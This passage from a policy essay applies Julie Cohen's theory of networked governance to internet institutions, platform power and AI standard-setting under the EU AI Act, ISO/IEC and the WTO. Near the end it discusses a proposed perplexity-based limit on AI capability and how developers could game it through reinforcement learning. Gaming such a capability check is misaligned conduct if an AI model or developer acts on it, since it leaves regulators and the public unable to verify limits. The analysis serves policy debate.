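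Cohen also writes, incorrectly, that nobody had ever used the IETF's procedure for administrative appeals. The organization's published appeals include several from the early 2000s. In 2003, for example, its Internet Architecture Board ruled on an appeal by the engineer Robert Elz about a specification for IPv6 addresses. The IETF therefore gives people a way to contest its decisions, but they have to understand both the technology and the procedure, and other senior participants judge the appeal.

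Multistakeholder bodies distribute power so differently that it is hard to generalize about them. IETF participants all have the same formal standing. ICANN gives each group its own powers. Governments, for instance, advise the board, which must explain in writing why it rejects any of their formal advice. The ITU lets companies and universities join for a fee but allows only states to vote on its treaties. These differences affect what a reformer could do. ICANN could give noncommercial users more seats, whereas the IETF has no unequal votes to correct and would have to make participation cheaper.

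### Why influence shows returns to scale

Cohen calls the overall pattern "extreme multistakeholderism". It rewards organizations with enough money to follow many forums at once and the connections to learn what happens in the closed ones. Cohen expects influence in such a system to show returns to scale, meaning that an organization that is already large and well connected gets more from each additional effort.

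A company whose lawyers know ICANN's procedures can use much of that knowledge at WIPO or in trade talks, and can raise an issue wherever its prospects look best. An advocacy group that can afford only one specialist has to choose a forum. If its opponents then move the issue elsewhere, the group has to start again.

Civil society groups try to reduce this disadvantage by forming international networks to share information and divide up the work. Business associations such as the International Chamber of Commerce and the International Trademark Association do the same with larger budgets, so cheap communication helps both sides and the difference in resources remains.

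Cohen presents this largely as a theoretical prediction and does not measure how often the richer side wins. It sometimes loses, as it did in 2012 when the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement by 478 votes to 39 after large street protests, even though the EU had already signed it. The protesters did not need equal access to the negotiations because an elected body still had to approve the result. When a technical committee or a group of regulators makes the final decision, opponents have no comparable opportunity to block it.

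### The case for self-governance

Mueller accepts that participation is unequal. As he told Hendrix, it takes time and money, and usually only specialists and businesses with a financial interest have enough of both. But he draws a different conclusion than Cohen does. In *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), an Internet Governance Project keynote speech, he argues that the word "multistakeholder" obscures the question of who decides. He thinks inviting everyone to speak is easy, and that the internet's institutions were unusual because they took authority away from states and gave it to a transnational community.

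Mueller defends this arrangement mostly on practical grounds. Domain names and network addresses have to be unique worldwide, and separate rules from 193 governments would fragment the system. Governments are also among the main sources of censorship and espionage. Mueller admits ICANN can be ugly and inefficient but thinks "all the known alternatives seem worse". He does not extend the argument to everything online, and says the existing institutions could not handle content moderation or digital currencies, for example.

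The argument is persuasive for a narrow coordinating task, but it is less clear that self-governing institutions can hold themselves accountable. ICANN's most important reform came in 2016, when the United States gave up its oversight of the domain name system. New bylaws allowed community groups to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors. As Mueller explained to Hendrix, the US government had made better accountability a condition of ending its oversight. The pressure came from a public authority outside ICANN, as it did with the GDPR two years later.

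Governments have since tried to take some authority back. The Internet Governance Project speech criticizes the US Federal Communications Commission for claiming power over how internet providers route traffic. That claim rested partly on net neutrality rules, which a federal appeals court struck down in January 2025. The speech also criticizes the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive for extending to the domain name system. The final directive, adopted in 2022, exempts the root servers at the top of that system but requires registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data and disclose it in response to justified requests. A return to state control can thus serve the same organized interests that did well under ICANN, since those who lost open access to WHOIS in 2018 have recovered part of it through this legislation.

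### Policy choices in technical language

Even people who gain access to these networks may have trouble recognizing the decisions made there. Engineers write internet standards, economists dominate trade and finance, and much environmental and labour regulation uses the vocabulary of auditors. Cohen argues that policy choices become embedded in technical specifications, where outsiders find them hard to identify and harder to change. Concerns that do not fit the experts' vocabulary, such as fundamental rights, may be left out altogether.

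The first Basel Accord on bank capital, from 1988, illustrates how this happens. It required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, after adjusting each asset for risk. A bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary business, $4 for a residential mortgage and nothing for a loan to the government of a developed country. These requirements made some kinds of lending more attractive than others, which legislatures might well have wanted to debate. Instead, a committee of central bankers and supervisors set them. Slaughter uses this committee as a prime example of a network reserved for rich countries. It admitted China, India and Brazil in 2009.

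Cohen's example is the internet's "end-to-end" design, which keeps the network simple and leaves most functions to the devices at its edges. The design was sound engineering, because such a network keeps working when parts of it fail, and it also reflected its designers' generally libertarian politics. The network carries harmful traffic as readily as any other, and users now have to live with the effects of a political preference that few of them knew was built into it.

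Cohen derives a paradox from this. Regulators need sophisticated tools to control complex, information-heavy activities, but the better they fit the tools to the activity, the less the public can follow what they are doing. In bank regulation, for example, the first Basel Accord ran to 30 pages and the third to 616, as Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England pointed out in 2012.

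Haldane and Madouros, however, thought the complexity was a mistake. They found that simple measures of a bank's debt predicted failure in the 2008 crisis better than elaborate risk-weighted ones. If they are right, regulators do not always have to choose between control and clarity, and some of the opacity that Cohen treats as a drawback of effective regulation is unnecessary. Simplicity will not help everywhere, since an encryption protocol has to be as complicated as its task requires.

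Publishing standards is a partial remedy. The IETF puts its standards, meeting records and most mailing-list archives online for free. Other bodies sell their standards, even when the law relies on them. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the European Commission had to disclose several toy safety standards because they formed part of EU law. Free access lets anyone read the standards, but readers who cannot understand them still depend on someone else to explain what is at stake. Some internet researchers have tried to do this. A 2017 document from the IETF's sister research organization lists questions that protocol designers can ask about effects on human rights, though nobody has to answer them.

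### Platforms as emergent sovereigns

Up to this point Cohen treats states as the hubs of governance networks and companies as participants. In the last part of the chapter, she asks whether dominant platforms have become hubs too. The traditional criteria for a state in international law are a territory, a permanent population, a government with authority over both, and the capacity to deal with other states. Cohen acknowledges that no company meets them on the conventional view, and claims only that platforms have a "practical sovereignty" that blurs these criteria.

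Platforms have no territory in the ordinary sense, since their offices and data centres stand on land that states govern. Cohen argues that they still control clearly bounded spaces, which users enter by logging in, and that Google and Facebook also own substantial parts of the internet's physical backbone. This is the weakest of the comparisons with states, because a user logged in to Facebook is still in Brazil or France and subject to that country's police.

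On population, Cohen says Facebook, Google and Apple each have billions of users. The sources in the notes support this for Facebook and Google but put Apple at an estimated 588 million users in 2016. Her argument about permanence is more interesting. People can close an account, but they may lose contacts, purchases and years of records, so leaving a platform is harder than changing most suppliers. Unlike citizens, however, they can belong to several platforms at once.

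Cohen's strongest claim is about enforcement. A platform can remove a post or suspend an account immediately, without going to court, and its software determines what users can do. It cannot arrest anyone, however, and states can still overrule it. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X, formerly Twitter, throughout the country for defying its orders. The company complied, paid its fines and was back online in October.

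Cohen calls platforms' recognition by other sovereigns "muddier". In 2017 Denmark announced an ambassador to the technology industry, and Microsoft's president imagined technology companies as a "neutral digital Switzerland". Facebook sent staff around the world to negotiate with governments over privacy. But lobbyists also negotiate with governments, and no state treats a platform as its legal equal. Companies can still bargain hard, as Meta did in August 2023 when it began blocking news in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law.

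An episode from the pandemic supports Cohen better than any of these comparisons. In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a system for phone apps that would warn people of contact with an infected person. It kept the record of contacts on each user's phone. Britain, France and Germany had planned to collect this information centrally, but iPhones restricted the Bluetooth functions that such apps needed. Germany and Britain switched to the companies' design within months, while France kept an app that worked poorly on iPhones. Many privacy experts preferred the companies' approach. Still, two firms had decided a question of public health policy for elected governments by setting the conditions of connection, which Castells calls network-making power.

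Cohen calls platforms an "arguable and emergent" case of private sovereignty, and she returned to their political power in 2025 when she wrote about tech oligarchy. The narrower claim that a company can set policy for states without being one does not depend on comparing platforms to states.

*Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance* criticizes two common proposals for making such companies accountable. One is to give civil society more influence through transparency, consultation and participation, but this runs into the same inequality of resources as at ICANN. The other is to hold platforms to the rule of law. The EU's Digital Services Act partly does this by requiring platforms to give reasons when they remove a post and to handle complaints. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decisions do not bind the platform, which still writes most of the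 rules it enforces.

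## What the analysis implies for international AI governance

Two of Cohen's later articles deal with AI, one focusing on the people who control the largest technology firms and the other on the data used to train AI models. Neither is about transnational standard-setting, so applying the 2019 framework to AI standards extends Cohen's argument, and Cohen has not endorsed the results.

### Tech oligarchs and artificial general intelligence

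In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen traces the power of the largest technology firms to a few extremely wealthy men. Some of that power comes from company law. Jodi Short, reviewing the article for Jotwell, mentions founders who keep their companies private or issue shares with unequal voting rights, which protects them from other shareholders. Cohen calls this power transnational because people around the world depend on the firms' infrastructure and cannot avoid the consequences. She also calls it personal because nobody made these men accept more accountability as their firms grew.

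Cohen treats the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches and then surpasses human intelligence, as one of their projects, alongside space colonies and gene editing. She reads it as a bid to displace people, such as employees, legislators and judges, whose moral objections might slow the project down. This claim about motive rests largely on manifestos and interviews, and is less well supported than the claim about concentrated control. Governments also want advanced AI for their own military and economic reasons.

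If Cohen is right about personal power, some obvious reforms, such as giving consumer groups more seats on a committee, will achieve little. The added seats may dilute a company's influence on the committee, but the founder still controls the company. In a January 2026 review for Jotwell, Ignacio Cofone similarly argues that model evaluations, watermarks and fixed risk tiers cannot substitute for confronting private control of essential infrastructure. The review applies Cohen's 2025 article to AI governance generally and does not discuss standards bodies or the 2019 framework.

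### Risk tests, alignment and training data

In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Cohen calls standards for assessing the risks of generative AI "a very good idea" and notes that no commonly agreed ones exist. But she warns that companies have an incentive to play down long-term risks, and that leaving the tests to them or to third parties creates moral hazard. She adds that the usual methods give too much weight to past experience, so they tend to miss new kinds of systemic risk.

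Cohen's main objection is that tests of models and their uses come too late. Developers train large models partly on web content from platforms built to hold people's attention. She blames this for models' tendency to invent facts, which she calls simulation, and to produce antisocial material, which she calls sociopathy. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers to document their training data, but Cohen thinks it still reveals too little about how the data shapes models because it focuses on the models and their uses.

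Cohen makes the same complaint about "alignment", the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. A Chinese technology law expert told her that from China, Western talk of alignment looks like an attempt to establish cultural hegemony over what AI produces. Chinese regulators have promoted training data that fits "core socialist values", which moves the contest over values from what a model produces to what it learns from. This reading of alignment comes from one expert and covers only part of the term's meaning, since a government that wants a model to follow the party line also needs it to follow instructions. Cohen also cites research by Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts suggesting that a model trained only on censored material may fail to recognize what the censors want removed.

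Cohen proposes that developers should have to disclose where their data comes from and how they structured it, and that regulators should enforce this duty. She suggests supply-chain restrictions like those on hazardous chemicals for data about what keeps users engaged, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated fake accounts. She also wants supervision of synthetic data, limits on the scale of data and energy use, and research into publicly maintained datasets.

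These proposals are largely for American regulators, and Cohen sets aside the objection that they might violate the First Amendment. A developer could also train its models abroad, much as the Bitcoin miners Cohen mentions crossed borders to escape restrictions. A disclosure rule must also specify what to disclose. Cohen starts from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a template by researchers, several of whom worked at Microsoft. If regulators made something like it compulsory, the questions in her 2019 chapter about who controls a standard would apply to it too.

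Cohen's doubts about scaling have held up less well. She writes of the "looming failure" of attempts to reach AGI by brute force with behavioural data. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Cohen did allow that better data and a different kind of human involvement might produce new capabilities. Some of the recent progress may have come that way, since developers increasingly train models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

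Cohen also thought that larger models and more data were "virtually certain" to make simulation and sociopathy worse. The evidence on invented facts is mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in autumn 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon did so on 4%. The problem has persisted as models have grown, but such a wide gap between two leading developers suggests that it depends heavily on how they train their models.

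### Who writes the standards for the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Many of these requirements are general. For instance, training data must be "sufficiently representative", and a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical detail.

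According to its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission first asks the standards bodies for a "harmonised standard". It did so for AI in May 2023 and amended the request in 2025. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the text, and anyone may comment during a public enquiry. The Commission then checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities treat a system that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a "presumption of conformity".

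A company may demonstrate compliance without following the standard, so this is not quite a mandated standard in Cohen's sense. But the alternative is likely to be more expensive and less certain. The Act goes further for certain biometric systems, where a provider must use an outside assessor unless it follows the standards in full, in which case it may assess itself. That is close to the moral hazard Cohen warns about. The request covers only high-risk systems. For general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, the EU has relied on a voluntary code of practice.

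It is hard to find out who sits on JTC 21. Its online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not their employer, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the committee's work. The Commission replied that, according to a committee questionnaire, civil society organizations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot easily check that breakdown, and an "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients.

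If Cohen is right about the accountability problem, organizations with more money should take part more fully, and the funding figures are consistent with that. The EU gives the European consumer body for standardization about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) about €366,000, for work on standards in every field. These groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process, but they have some influence. An organization representing small businesses chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the one on inclusiveness.

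In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) denied responsibility for what the standards bodies write and how they go about it. The Ombudsman pointed to *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 ruling in which the EU's highest court treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law and relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the drafting. The Commission then accepted that it had a duty to monitor the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 without a vote, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found a number of problems.

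The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and considered the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but proposed ways to make the standards bodies more open (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). This is better oversight than Cohen's account would suggest. It is still limited, because the Ombudsman can criticize the Commission but has no authority over CEN or CENELEC.

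### Free access to harmonised standards

The March 2024 ruling on toy safety standards, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, shows that a court can give the public access to this kind of law. Two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that decision. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because the standards had legal effects and the people they applied to therefore had to be able to read them.

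The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It adds that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. On this reading, the public gains access only after the important choices have been made. The ruling also threatens the business of the organizations that sell standards. In late 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sued the Commission over the disclosure of European standards that contain their text.

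The first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has now reached this stage. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October 2026. By the Commission's own reasoning, the public is now entitled to read the standard, but not the record of how the committee wrote it.

### From ISO to the World Trade Organization

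Much of the vocabulary of AI standards comes from a joint ISO and IEC committee. The committee's first chair worked for Huawei, and an American organization runs its secretariat. CEN and CENELEC adopted the committee's standard on AI terminology as a European one in 2023. They could not do the same with ISO/IEC 42001, the committee's standard for managing AI within an organization, because the European Commission judged it unsuitable for the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company might therefore follow the ISO/IEC standard carefully and still focus more on dangers to its business than on dangers to the public.

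If Cohen is right about unchecked authority, whoever controls the content of a dominant standard can impose their policies on everyone else. The Commission's refusal shows that a public authority with a large market can resist. Countries with smaller markets may find resisting harder, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade makes departures from international standards easier to challenge. In 2002 Peru won a case against an EU rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, because an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under that name with a qualifier. A government whose rules for AI in medical devices departed from an ISO/IEC standard could face a similar complaint.

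The WTO agreement covers goods but not services, so it reaches AI inside a medical device more easily than an online chatbot. The EU would presumably defend its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 under the agreement's exception for unsuitable standards. And since the WTO's appeals body stopped working, a government that loses a case can stall. The agreement is more likely to have an effect through officials who copy the international standard to avoid an argument than through formal rulings.

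Regulatory arbitrage leads us to expect that opponents of a rule will look for another place to fight it. Opponents of the AI Act could do so within the EU. In July 2025 executives of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. The private committee writing the standards was also late, which helped to postpone the law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in November the Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the final amendment postponed the rules for systems such as hiring software by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products follow in August 2028.

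Authoritarian governments could easily adopt standards of this type while keeping political control over AI. China could apply the international standard for managing AI and still require models to support the party's views, because a management standard mostly concerns a company's procedures. Democracies have also made exceptions for themselves. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its standards will not apply to them.

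Cohen's last problem, the opacity of technical language, fits this case best. Under the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, drafters should use wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and also avoid interpreting the law. They can hardly do both, because if the Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and the standard has to provide a reproducible test, someone on the committee must decide what is appropriate. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organization BEUC called for a check on new product laws to ensure that they do not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies.

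### A proposed limit on AI capability

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a better model scores lower. For example, a model that gives every word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

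Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a perplexity limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Such training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models kept improving.

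This proposal binds nobody. If developers did adopt it, Cohen's framework suggests that it would matter who chose the text. A perplexity score means little unless readers know what the model had to predict, and the record that OpenAI published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) was measured on the company's own code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Whoever chose the common text could favour models that were good at other things.

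Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning is a prediction of regulatory arbitrage in Cohen's sense, since developers would work around the measure without openly breaking the agreement. Enforcement would be awkward for the reason Cohen gives in discussing the authoritarian end run. Governments and companies that rely on a leading developer's models would hurt themselves by cutting it off, and a state might quietly tolerate violations by its own national champion. The public would have no formal say. How far AI should be allowed to exceed human ability is a highly political question, but under this proposal it would appear as a number that few people could interpret.

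The WTO agreement would not help to spread such a limit while the limit is only a private agreement among a few AI companies. In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that an international standard must come from a body open to the relevant institutions of all WTO members. Taking the measure to ISO would meet that requirement and give other countries a say, though it might take years.

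The proposal also complicates Cohen's picture of tech oligarchs, since two of the people leading the pursuit of AGI are asking for limits on it. But they would help write those limits, as one would expect from Cohen's theory of private rule-making.

### The case for expert bodies

Under the AI Act, setting standards has taken longer than amending the law, although defenders of technical standards usually say that experts work faster than legislatures. Almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request for standards and the first published reference to one, while the EU amended the law less than a year after the Commission proposed the change. A small group can move faster, as the four days between OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply show, but it does so by leaving most people out.

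The argument from expertise is stronger. Few legislators could design a reproducible test of whether an AI system resists tampering, or would have foreseen that developers could use reinforcement learning to get around a perplexity limit. The Commission makes this argument for industry's central role in JTC 21, adding that companies are the main users of the standards. This is a reason to include companies, but it doesn't justify keeping participants' affiliations secret.

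Expert bodies can also help countries agree. American, Chinese and European engineers can settle on a definition of "machine learning" even when their governments agree on little else, and shared definitions make it easier to compare test results across borders. Milton Mueller's defence of internet self-governance is most convincing for narrow coordinating tasks like this, and much less so for deciding how much risk people should have to accept.

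Technical and political decisions are difficult to separate in practice, but a law can do more to separate them than the AI Act does. Engineers are well placed to decide how to measure the rate at which a hiring system rejects qualified women, but a legislature should decide how large a gap between women and men is acceptable. The Act does not set a figure for that gap.
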